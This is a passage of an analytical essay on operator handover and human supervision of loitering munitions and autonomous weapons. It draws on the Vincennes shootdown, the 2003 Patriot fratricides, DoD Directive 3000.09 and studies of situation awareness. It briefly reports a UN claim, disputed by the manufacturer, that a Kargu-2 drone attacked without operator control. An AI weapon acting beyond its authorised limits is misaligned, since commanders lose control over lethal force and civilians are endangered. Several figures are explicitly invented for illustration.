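An incoming operator who hears "we're tracking an air-defence radar" will tend to interpret what she sees next on that assumption. She may think that an arriving vehicle is probably bringing a new crew and that a departing truck is probably fetching ammunition. If she had heard "we're tracking something that might be a weather radar", the same traffic could look like meteorologists arriving and leaving.

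People hold on to mistaken explanations even when they formed them on their own. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open, no indicator showed that it had, and hundreds of alarms went off in a short time. According to Cummings and colleagues, the plant's operators concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored some of the information that did not fit. Unlike those operators, someone who receives an explanation in a briefing may never see the evidence behind it.

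Agreement among the people already in the room makes this worse. Three others on the Vincennes supported the information coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending. Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they had picked it up from the same voice circuit, their agreement added little evidence to the coordinator's report. An operator who joins a team cannot easily tell whether its members formed the same opinion independently or got it from a single source.

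Even Carlson, the sceptic on the Sides, accepted part of the first account. His crew told him that the Vincennes had designated the contact an F-14. He told the U.S. Naval Institute that he then questioned whether this F-14 was dangerous but did not press the question of whether it was an F-14. He later regretted not pushing for a second look at the identification.

### What changed before the new operator arrived

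An operator who takes over at 18:00 sees only the current scene. She might see a white van parked beside the radar, but her predecessor saw it arrive at 17:30 and saw two people carry a stretcher indoors. The van has not moved since, so nothing on the screen draws her attention to it.

Trends are lost in the same way. The large display on the Vincennes could not show height as it changed, so people had to read the figures from smaller screens and remember the earlier ones. One air controller remembered the airliner at 9,000 feet when it was 20 miles away and at 7,700 feet at 15 miles. The tapes matched his first figure but showed the aircraft at 11,000 feet at 15 miles. With only two readings, one error made a climbing aircraft seem to be descending.

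Fogarty calculated that Rogers himself learned of the aircraft as a possible threat only about halfway through its flight, roughly 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. The mistake behind the F-14 label had already begun. The sailor who identified the aircraft had selected it as it left Bandar Abbas, and his equipment kept interrogating transponders near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The inquiry concluded that the military code could have come from an aircraft still on the ground there. The label that reached other people did not show where the code had come from.

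An operator taking over a munition could inherit a target match without knowing what it was based on. The software may have made the match from a clear image at close range, or from a brief signal behind a ridge an hour earlier. If the display shows only a coloured box around the target, the operator cannot tell which.

### How ten caveats survive

A simple calculation, with invented figures, gives a sense of how fast small losses add up. Suppose the outgoing operator has ten caveats to pass on, such as the clinic, the twice-rejected match and the stored instruction to search a second area. Each has a 90% chance of surviving the handover, independently of the others. The chance that all ten survive is

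0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If there is a second handover under the same conditions, each caveat has to survive twice, and the chance falls to

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

On average, the incoming operator knows nine of the ten caveats after one handover and about eight after two, so anyone who scored each briefing would rate it fairly good. For a single handover to have a 90% chance of passing on all ten, each caveat would need about a 99% chance of being passed on.

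Caveats are often lost together because the losses share a cause. A tired operator forgets more of them, and one who forgets the clinic will probably forget the ambulance route as well. Suppose four handovers in five are calm, and each caveat has a 99% chance of surviving them. The fifth is rushed, and each caveat has only a 54% chance. The average is still 90%, but the chance that all ten survive is 0.72, compared with 0.35 if the losses were independent. In the rushed handovers, however, between four and five caveats are lost on average, and all ten almost never survive. A unit that recorded only its overall average would miss this. The rushed handovers are also likely to be the ones that happen during an attack.

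Including one caveat in a briefing can also mean leaving out another. If there are ten caveats but only time for nine, and the outgoing operator drops a different one each day, each caveat is passed on 90% of the time, but no incoming operator receives all ten.

The chance that a caveat gets passed on is probably different at the second handover than at the first. The middle operator knows some caveats only because the first operator mentioned them, and she may pass on "be careful with the northern radar" without the reason. She may also rediscover a lost caveat, such as by noticing the clinic on the video. The caveats also differ in importance, and losing nine minor ones could matter less than losing the one about the clinic.

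### What a fresh operator can catch

A new operator's ignorance can be useful. The outgoing operator may have settled on "air-defence radar" half an hour earlier and stopped questioning it. The incoming operator has no past decision to defend and needs an explanation anyway, so she may ask whether the identification is correct.

The case of the Sides gives this limited support. Carlson looked at a contact that another ship had already labelled and listed what did not fit the label: it was climbing, it was slow, it had no radar switched on, and there was no precedent for an F-14 attacking ships. With nearly the same data, he reached a better judgement than the crew who had supplied the label. Cox writes that Carlson assessed the contact as a civilian airliner, but the inquiry and Carlson's own interview support only the weaker claim that he thought it was not a threat.

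Factors other than a fresh eye could also explain the difference. The Sides was not in the gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. Carlson was also a critic of Rogers, and gave his interview after he knew what the aircraft was. Separating the effect of freshness from the effects of distance and hindsight would require comparing newcomers with people who had watched from the start, under the same pressure.

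His doubt also made no difference, because he deferred to the ship he thought had better information. An incoming operator is under similar pressure. Her predecessor has watched for hours and she has just arrived, so when the screen doesn't match what he told her, she can reasonably suspect that she is the one who has missed something.

A new operator who relies only on what she sees can also be wrong. If the outgoing operator rejected a target because of something he saw at 17:30, and she re-examines it at 18:10 using only the current image, she may reverse a correct decision. A fresh look works best when the evidence is still visible, as the airliner's climb and civilian code were on both ships' screens. The stretcher that went indoors half an hour ago is no longer on any screen, so she will know about it only if he tells her.

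## The limits an operator must keep in view during an engagement

The stretcher matters because the commander may have approved the attack believing that no civilians were near the radar. That belief is one of the engagement's limiting factors, the conditions that restrict what a weapon may do or can reliably do. An incoming operator has to learn these conditions and which have changed since the last check.

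### Four groups of limits

Legal and command limits determine what the weapon may attack and how much harm the attack may cause. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians, attacks that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. It also gives special protection to some sites, such as hospitals. Commanders add rules of engagement, orders on when and against whom their forces may use weapons. Anduril's Altius drone operates under such a command limit. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

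A protected site can be right next to a military one. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, mentions a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Whatever caused that strike, an operator who knew only the outline of such a base would not know where the school was.

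Mission limits cover the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, has a narrow target type because it seeks out and destroys only enemy radar emitters. This limit excludes trucks and houses, but it doesn't prevent the drone from attacking a radar beside a clinic.

Technical limits include endurance, sensor quality and the delay on the data link. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data connection, according to Just Security. An operator who was unsure about a target therefore had to decide while the link still worked.

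The conditions in which engineers tested a weapon are also a technical limit, and this one is harder to notice. If they tested the valley munition's image software only over dry ground in summer, it may make more mistakes in snow, even though the match on the screen looks just as convincing. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects operationally. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects continuously after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and the ten included surveillance and planning tools, so the survey is weak evidence of how common the problem is in weapons. But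 it suggests that an operator shouldn't assume someone else is checking whether the weapon still suits the conditions.

The human limits are the operator's workload and reaction time. Anduril describes one person commanding teams of autonomous systems. If that person has to approve every attack, the number of drones that can safely attack within a minute depends on how quickly they can study the pictures.

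These human limits can change at handover, even though the weapon and the valley stay the same. An incoming operator who already supervises four munitions and accepts three more is responsible for seven. The outgoing operator may have managed his three comfortably and see no reason to mention workload.

### How limits expire

Some limits expire at a known time. If the commander permits attacks until 19:00, the operator can check the limit against a clock. Others, such as fuel, run down gradually, and the display can show how much is left.

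The limits that depend on events are harder to keep track of. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a house that enemy forces have been using, which stops being a military objective once they no longer use it. The house looks the same from the air, so an operator who did not see the soldiers leave, or does not know that their presence was the reason for the attack, has nothing to prompt them to reassess the target.

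A gunner who fires at a house decides shortly before the shell lands. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) explains that people can decide to use force further in advance with an autonomous weapon, because something in its surroundings triggers it. Their decision then rests on assumptions about what the situation will be when the weapon strikes. One question Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac say states still need to answer is how far in advance people may make the evaluations the law requires.

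Lawyers also disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. The 2020 study by Boulanin and colleagues puts the start at activation, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on, even if the sensors have not found it yet. On this view, an operator who takes over during the search joins an attack already under way. The assumptions behind the attack could fail at any time after activation, so she should check them when she arrives, before the munition finds a target.

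### An estimate made at 14:05

At 14:05 an operator studies a radar that a munition should reach at about 14:25. He sees two soldiers at the radar and a farmer outside a shed 60 metres away. He reports one civilian within 100 metres, and the commander approves the attack provided that there are never more than two civilians within that distance. At 14:15 a new operator takes over, and her screen shows "Civilians: 1".

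The count was correct at 14:05, but a person walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers nearly 1.7 kilometres in 20 minutes, and a car at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than 13. The people beside the radar at 14:25 may therefore have been far outside the picture when he counted.

To see that the estimate has lapsed, the new operator needs to know:

- when someone last looked at the ground, which may be well before the time on the approval
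- which area the camera covered, and what it could not show, such as the inside of the shed
- what the estimate assumed, for instance that a checkpoint would keep the road closed
- what could make it wrong, in this case a school 400 metres away where lessons end at 14:15
- how many civilians the commander was prepared to accept

With this information, she can work out that the first pupils could reach the radar at about 14:20, so she has to look again between then and the last abort point, whatever the screen shows. If she doesn't have it, she has no reason to doubt the count. And if she copies the count into her own log at 14:15, it will look new even though it is ten minutes old.

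How fast an estimate goes out of date depends on the place. If groups of people arrive near the radar independently, at an average of r groups an hour, the chance that nobody arrives within t hours is

P = e^(−rt).

On a farm track where one group arrives every two hours on average, the chance that nobody arrives in the 20 minutes between a count and the strike is about 85%. On a village street with six arrivals an hour, it is about 14%. Counting again five minutes before the strike raises the figure for the street to 61%, which is still a poor basis for an attack, so the operator would have to keep watching until the last abort point. These rates are invented, and real arrivals are rarely independent, since dozens of people arrive together when a school lets out. But the difference between the track and the street suggests that a single rule, such as treating every estimate as good for 20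 minutes, would work badly.

The strike may also happen later than 14:25. If a ridge blocks the munition's view of the radar until 14:40, the estimate will be 35 minutes old by then, and nobody has decided to rely on it for that long.

The estimate can also become out of date when nobody has moved, because whether civilian harm is excessive depends on what the attack is expected to achieve. If the helicopters cancel their flight at 14:12, destroying the radar is probably worth less, and harm that the commander would have accepted at 14:05 may no longer be acceptable. An operator who watches only the ground around the target would miss this change.

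The description of a target can also become outdated. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The boundary of the search area still applies, and the vehicles are still tanks, but the description no longer clearly identifies which tanks the drones may attack.

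This also affects how the United States classifies the weapon. Under American policy, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A swarm that starts choosing among scattered tanks may have become an autonomous weapon mid-flight, without any change to its software. An incoming operator who is told that the target is the tank formation needs to know when someone last saw the tanks in formation.

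### Three kinds of control

A 2020 study by Boulanin and colleagues groups the measures that keep a weapon within its limits into three kinds of control, and proposes combining them. The study came out of a joint project between the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It drew on law, ethics, military practice and an expert workshop held in June 2019.

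Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict its targets, tasks and effects, and when and where it operates. They also include a fail-safe and ways to deactivate the weapon. In the valley, these controls would be the target profile, the boundary, the closing time and the munition's programmed response to a lost link.

Controls on the environment apply to the area where the weapon operates. A force can restrict the weapon to areas without civilians, or keep civilians out during the operation. The checkpoint on the road is one such control.

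Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary. The operator's camera view and abort command belong here.

One kind of control can partly make up for another. A force might reasonably give a weapon a larger search area over empty sea than over a valley with villages. If the soldiers at the checkpoint leave at 14:10, the control on the environment ends, and the commander has to shrink the search area, watch more closely or call off the attack.

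A change of operator affects each kind of limit differently. The parameters stay with the munition unless the new station overwrites them. The checkpoint depends on soldiers who may never have spoken to the incoming operator and may not know that they should now call her when they leave. Supervision depends on the operator personally, so it lapses whenever neither operator is paying attention.

The experts at the workshop disagreed about how much of this people will always have to do. Some thought sufficiently advanced weapons could eventually overcome the legal difficulties, leaving users with less to control during an attack. Others thought the law requires people to make judgements about context and value however good the technology becomes. According to the study, both groups accepted that users would need at least the three kinds of control. Their disagreement therefore matters less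 for handovers today than for how much future operators might safely leave to the weapon.

### The American rule on stopping or asking

Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. Its current public text, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing, training and doctrine that provide enough confidence that a weapon will complete engagements within a time, area and other constraints consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

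In a simple case, the valley munition finds a radar at 18:58 and needs four minutes to reach it. Its permission ends at 19:00, so it either breaks off or sends the operator a request for more time. The software can work this out by itself from its clock and the munition's speed.

The choice between ending the engagement and asking the operator for input matters more after a handover. A commander might set the limit at 19:00 because an aid convoy will use the road after that. An operator who takes over at 18:50 and knows the time limit but not the reason for it may think two extra minutes are harmless and approve them. Asking the operator is a good safeguard only when she knows why the limit exists. Ending the engagement is safer here, though it might not be for a ship under missile attack. If the link has failed, it is the only option left under the rule.

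The directive also ties the constraints to what the commander and operator intend, which a munition can't sense. Although it can detect that it is about to leave a boundary someone set, it can't detect that the boundary no longer serves its purpose, or that the incoming operator understands that purpose differently from her predecessor.

This part of the directive mainly sets a standard for designing, testing and preparing weapons. It applies to semi-autonomous as well as autonomous systems, but the directive excludes mines, unarmed platforms and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also calls for monitoring to identify when changes in a weapon's design or operating environment require more testing, which is relevant to the snow example.

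The Pentagon is revising the directive, so the stop-or-ask rule may not stay as it is. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update within 90 days, but the new version was still not public at the end of September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul based on Washington Post reporting.

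Other changes suggest that limits may loosen, but none settles what will happen to this rule. The US military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April but not published, anticipates AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. At the United Nations talks in September, the United States and Russia forced negotiators to remove a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays reporting by the Washington Post. If people review targets less often before a strike, the limits set beforehand matter more.

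### Limits in the software and limits in the operator's head

In the valley engagement, the munition enforces some limits, and others exist only in the operator's memory. If the software ends the engagement at 19:00, an incoming operator who has never heard of the deadline can't overrun it by accident. To keep to a limit that the munition doesn't enforce, she needs the outgoing operator to tell her about it, and she has to remember it.

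| Limit | Can the munition enforce it? | What the operator still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| No attack after 19:00 | Yes, with a clock | Why the attack has to end then |
| Stay inside the valley | Yes, as long as it knows its position | Whether civilians have moved into the area |
| No more than two strikes by the whole team | Only if the munitions share a reliable count | Whether another unit has already hit the target |
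| Spare the radar beside the clinic | Only if someone has entered the location | Whether the clinic has moved |
| No more than two civilians nearby | Partly, if the camera can distinguish people and they are outdoors | Who is indoors, and when someone last looked |
| No excessive civilian harm | Not reliably | What the attack is still expected to achieve |

Encoding limits in the munition also leaves fewer to brief. In the earlier calculation, ten caveats that each had a 90% chance of being passed on had about a 35% chance of all being passed on in one handover. If the munition reliably enforces six of them, the briefing has to cover only four, and the chance that all four are passed on is about 66%. However, those four are likely to be the ones that were too complicated to encode.

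The table's last row is the hardest to turn into software. Boulanin and colleagues point out that expected civilian harm and military advantage are both hard to quantify, and that no fixed ratio connects them. Many experts therefore think that statistical tools can support the decision but cannot replace it. A munition could enforce a ceiling of two civilians, but a person has to decide whether that ceiling is acceptable for a given radar at a given time.

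Software also can't enforce a limit that nobody entered. If a clinic opens in an empty farmhouse an hour after launch, the munition has no record of it. The outgoing operator may have seen patients arrive and decided to avoid the building, in which case only his decision protects it. An incoming operator who sees a list of active restrictions on her screen may reasonably assume the list is complete.

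An encoded limit can also stay in force after it has stopped serving its purpose. To protect the clinic, an operator might set a 200-metre no-attack radius around it. If the staff then move their patients to a school outside that area, the munition will keep avoiding an empty building while the patients have no protection. The new operator would have to know that the limit was meant to protect the patients to see that it should move with them.

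Operators can also mistake a rule for a technical limit on the weapon. According to Just Security, some weapons could operate with full autonomy, but armed forces field them as semi-autonomous purely because of doctrine and policy. The manufacturer of the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, says that its strike missions are meant to be carried out entirely by a human operator. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against retreating forces without a data connection to an operator, which led some analysts to suggest that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this. An incoming operator who thinks that the software blocks unapproved attacks, when only a written procedure forbids them, will not take care to prevent them herself. The US directive calls for displays that show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform.

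It makes sense to encode any limit defined by a place, a time or a count, and to record the reason beside it. For limits that need judgement, the software can at least enforce an expiry time. For example, it might stop the munition from beginning its approach if the latest civilian estimate is more than five minutes old, so that forgetting to check delays the attack, though a mobile radar might drive away in the meantime. The software can confirm only that someone entered a new estimate, so an operator who is tired or trusts the previous count can type the same number again without looking at the picture.

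## How a supervising operator loses awareness, and what the interface can do

When the munition has worked properly all afternoon, an operator is most likely to retype an old number without checking it. He can lose track of what is happening in the valley while still at his station, and he will then have little to tell the operator who relieves him.

### Out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and slower intervention that can follow when a person monitors automation instead of doing the task. Mica Endsley and E. O. Kiris wrote about it in their 1995 article *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Someone who flies a drone by hand has to know where it is to make each correction, but the munition in the valley keeps flying whether or not its operator knows its position. He can stop checking for ten minutes without anything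 going wrong, so nothing prompts him to start again.

In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) concludes that supervisors can't reasonably be expected to stay alert all the time. Even experienced air traffic controllers have had trouble in passive roles, and tiredness makes the problem worse. Puscas also describes what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to have the information needed when it fails.

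Suppose a munition selects a wrong target in 5% of engagements, and its operator, who has learned to expect mistakes, catches 80% of them. Wrong strikes then happen in 1% of engagements. A better munition selects a wrong target in only 1% of engagements, but its operator has hardly ever seen a mistake and catches 20%. Wrong strikes then fall only to 0.8% of engagements, even though the munition makes a fifth as many mistakes. These numbers are invented, and real catch rates might fall less steeply, but a force that tests only the munition would not learn how much they fall.

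*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments with highly automated inland vessels which suggest that people need more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simplified scenarios. It also cites a controlled study in which operators did worse when supervising three vessels than one.

These are takeovers, so the findings apply only partly to aborting an attack. In the earlier example, an operator who needed 5 seconds to react had to see the truck when the munition was still 600 metres away. If he needs 20 seconds, the distance grows to 1.5 kilometres. Pressing an abort button is easier than taking the helm of a ship, so the real figure is probably lower. But an operator who is out of the loop must first work out which munition is diving, and at what.

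### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, can affect an operator even when he is looking straight at the evidence. Suppose the munition's software correctly identifies thirty air-defence radars, then mistakes a weather radar for another. The operator studies the picture expecting to see an air-defence radar, and thinks he sees one. If the munition needs his approval, he gives it. The approval step has then added almost no protection, even though it worked as designed.

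*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends consistent design, especially for systems likely to be upgraded, because people carry over habits from the old version.

Operators can also trust a machine too little. After five false matches in a morning, an operator may dismiss a sixth that is real, or mistake a genuine warning for another glitch. A good interface therefore has to help him match his trust roughly to how reliable the software is in the current conditions. Making the software look more convincing would also increase his trust when it is wrong.

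### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best military evidence on these problems comes from the Patriot, an American air defence system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three aircrew. A Patriot battery also locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery.

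*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the problem to the system's origins. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. The logic for its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything it detected would have been a warhead. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and identification is much harder. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

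That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control each step. The Army came out of the war confident in the system. According to Bode and Watts, it then cut the training and experience it required of Patriot crews. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision on the Tornado.

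The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The system sent the aircraft an identification request and got no answer. Bode and Watts recount from the British inquiry that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry also found that the software's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, although the crew only needed protection from the ones Iraq had. Broader criteria let the software recognize more missiles, but also make it more likely to misclassify aircraft that fly like them.

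The crews did sometimes doubt what was on their screens. A reporter who accompanied Patriot units described operators wondering whether the targets they saw were real, because the system kept showing ballistic missiles that did not exist. They had no good way to find out within a minute.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. About a week later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the display. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries under him were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired and destroyed the F-18.

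This was mode confusion, the same error that an operator can make when taking over a drone. Hawley writes that the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The precaution had made this confusion possible. Before the change, everyone could assume that a Patriot in automatic mode would fire, but afterwards it would fire only after someone gave what sounded like a preparatory order. If the director had gone off duty an hour earlier, he might have told his relief that the launchers were on standby without mentioning the automatic mode that made the order dangerous.

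Hawley blames the Army's naive trust in automation and its poor preparation of crews. He is not a neutral witness, because he had argued for caution in 1992 without success. But the general in charge of air defence had similar concerns when he asked for an inquiry in 2004. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, the general was worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley quotes him asking the laboratory how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

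*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces the Patriot's malfunction to a disconnect between Army users and the contractors who wrote the software, and argues that a better Army culture could not have prevented it. The two accounts mostly explain different steps. The disconnect could explain why the software classified a Tornado as a missile, and misplaced trust could explain why nobody stopped the launch. For the F-18, the order to the launchers seems at least as important as the false track, because the track would have done no harm if the launchers had stayed on standby.

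The shootings are a good comparison for autonomous weapons in one respect, because a Patriot in automatic mode fires unless its operator stops it. They are less relevant to a munition that circles for an hour, since its operator has time to check a doubtful target match. Neither shooting is known to have involved a change of operator.

### Two ways to measure awareness

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, measures what an operator is aware of during a simulation. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions with checkable answers. In the valley, the questions might be how much fuel the munition has, whether the vehicle beside the radar is military, and whether the munition will pass the last abort point within a minute. Nobody can freeze a real engagement, so the method can be used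 only in simulators.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks people to rate themselves after the task. They score how well they understood the situation, how much attention they had to give (the supply) and how much the situation required (the demand). The researcher then calculates

awareness = understanding + supply − demand.

The two methods can rank the same operators in opposite order. Suppose two operators have each watched the valley for an hour when the simulation freezes. One has missed the ambulance and thinks the afternoon has been quiet. The other has seen it and is worried about how long its crew will stay. The scores below are invented, and each rating is out of ten.

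| | Operator who missed the ambulance | Operator who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to six questions | 2 | 5 |
| Understanding (three ratings) | 8, 8, 8 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Supply of attention (four ratings) | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| Demand on attention (three ratings) | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8 |
| SART score | 24 + 28 − 6 = 46 | 15 + 28 − 24 = 19 |

The operator who missed the ambulance gets the higher SART score partly because he missed it. He doesn't know what he failed to understand, and a scene with fewer complications seems less demanding. A 1998 comparison by Endsley and others is consistent with this. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the comparison found SAGAT captured how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART was closer to how confident they felt. The paper also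 cites a 2022 meta-analysis of 678 effects from 77 papers as a reason to examine the parts of awareness separately instead of relying on one total.

SART is still useful because its demand ratings show which displays people find hard to follow, and the questionnaire does not interrupt the task. But an operator's confidence that he understands the situation is weak evidence that he does.

### A vest that vibrates

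Wang and colleagues tested whether touch could help people who monitor autonomous vehicles. Eighteen students and researchers monitored simulated hazards approaching a car or a drone, using screens alone, a vibrating vest alone, and both together. The vest buzzed at a point matching each hazard's direction, and for the drone it also showed height. Up to three vehicles or drones closed in from about 50 metres at 15 metres per second. Each participant did three trials in each of the six conditions and filled in the SART and a workload questionnaire after every trial.

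| Vehicle | Display | SART score | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Screens only | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| Car | Vest only | 23.7 | 4.6 |
| Car | Screens and vest | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| Drone | Screens only | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| Drone | Vest only | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Drone | Screens and vest | 21.5 | 5.8 |

Both vest conditions scored significantly higher overall than screens alone. For understanding specifically, only the vest combined with screens was rated significantly higher than screens alone. An operator can learn from a buzz that something is coming from behind and below, but he still has to look to see what it is.

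These scores are self-ratings, so they have the weakness just described. After each trial, participants said how many hazards there had been, where they came from and in what order, but the paper does not report how often they were right, so it is unclear whether the vest made people better informed or only more confident. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the vest did not add to workload, but by their own calculation the test had only 39% power on that measure, so it could easily have missed a real increase. The drone scenario had 14 possible hazard positions and the car scenario had eight, which may partly explain the lower scores for the drone.

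The participants only watched and reported, with no weapon to stop, no time limit for answering and nobody to relieve them. Sessions lasted up to two hours in total, with breaks. Every trial contained a hazard and a sound to announce it, whereas an operator in the valley might wait three hours for one buzz.

### Measuring the operator while he works

A real engagement can't be paused to question the operator, so some researchers try to estimate awareness from physiological signals. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025), 31 people ran a simulated cockpit in which they tracked a target, moved fuel between tanks, answered radio calls and watched for faults. This Endsley is Tristan Endsley, not the author of the definition. The participants wore six kinds of sensor, including an electrode cap that recorded brain activity and glasses that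 tracked their eyes. Every two minutes or so, the simulation froze and they answered 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91, such as whether a pump was on, whether a tank was filling, or whether it would break its limit within 30 seconds.

Smith and colleagues then built statistical models to predict the scores from the signals. They measured accuracy with Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions on data the model has not seen and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A model that combined all six sensors reached 0.41 for total awareness, and one that used only the electrode cap and the glasses reached 0.48, on 30 people. When the researchers shuffled the scores so they no longer matched the signals, the models did worse than guessing the average, which indicates that the signals carry some information about awareness.

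That is still far from a system that could warn of a drowsy operator. Each score was an average over three consecutive trials, or about six minutes, while the last abort point can arrive within seconds. The results may also look better than they should, because neighbouring averages share some of the same answers and the models had usually been trained on the neighbours. The researchers tested the models on new trials from people whose other trials were in the training data, so the figures don't show how well the method would work for an operator the models had no data on. They also didn't try using the predictions to change the display while someone was working. Most of the participants had no training in maintaining awareness.

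False readings would also be harmful. If the system wrongly reported that an operator had lost track of the situation, a commander might replace him mid-approach with someone who knew less about it. The commander might also stop checking on an operator whom the system wrongly reported as alert.

### What the screen can show

The simplest aid is a display of the weapon's limits and the time remaining. Puscas says an interface should include cues about the automation's mode and the boundaries of what it can handle. In the valley, the display might show that permission ends in 12 minutes, that the boundary is 900 metres ahead and that the last abort point is 40 seconds away. This needs no new science, and the operator can read it at a glance.

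Countdowns take up attention, though. An operator with seven munitions would have seven sets of them. A countdown can also tempt him to use all the time shown. If the link slows down and a stop command takes 2 seconds to arrive instead of 1, the last moment to abort comes a second earlier than the clock suggests. Counting down to a point somewhat before the real limit would be safer.

A display that shows the consequences of a mode is more useful than one that shows only the mode. Before the F-18 was hit, a display could have shown correctly that the batteries were automatic and the launchers were on standby, and the director would still have had to work out what the combination meant. With a line such as "Any launcher made ready will fire", he would not have had to. But the designers would have had to foresee that combination, which commanders had improvised days earlier in the middle of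 a war.

Alerts as a limit approaches save the operator from having to watch the countdowns. Software can work out from a clock or a fuel gauge when to sound them, so these alerts should seldom be wrong. Alerts that depend on recognising something in a picture are much less reliable. Suppose the munition checks once a minute for civilians near its target, and civilians are there in one check out of 500. The software detects them 95% of the time and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other checks. In 500 checks it will give about one correct alert and ten false ones, so the chance that any given alert is correct is

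0.95 / (0.95 + 9.98) ≈ 9%.

An operator who has dismissed ten alerts in a row will probably dismiss the eleventh. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% raises the chance that an alert is real to about 49%, but it usually makes the system miss more civilians. The interface could let a doubtful alert delay the attack without demanding an immediate decision, so that a false alarm adds only a minute of circling.

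Designers of autonomous ships are working on something similar. A draft International Maritime Organization code requires a vessel to notify the operator and enter a predefined safe state when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. Christensen and colleagues built a prototype in which an AI model that interprets camera images chooses a cautious manoeuvre from approved options, or holds the boat in place, until a person takes over. They tested it on 40 harbour scenes and in a run on the water. Models that responded in under 10 seconds retained most of the scene understanding of slower ones.

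At the speed used earlier, a munition covers 600 metres in 10 seconds, so a check like this would suit the search phase better than the dive. The munition's equivalent of holding position is to climb away and circle, which uses fuel and may let a mobile radar escape. A crew defending a ship against a missile cannot wait safely at all. The harbour trials also had no enemy trying to fool the camera.

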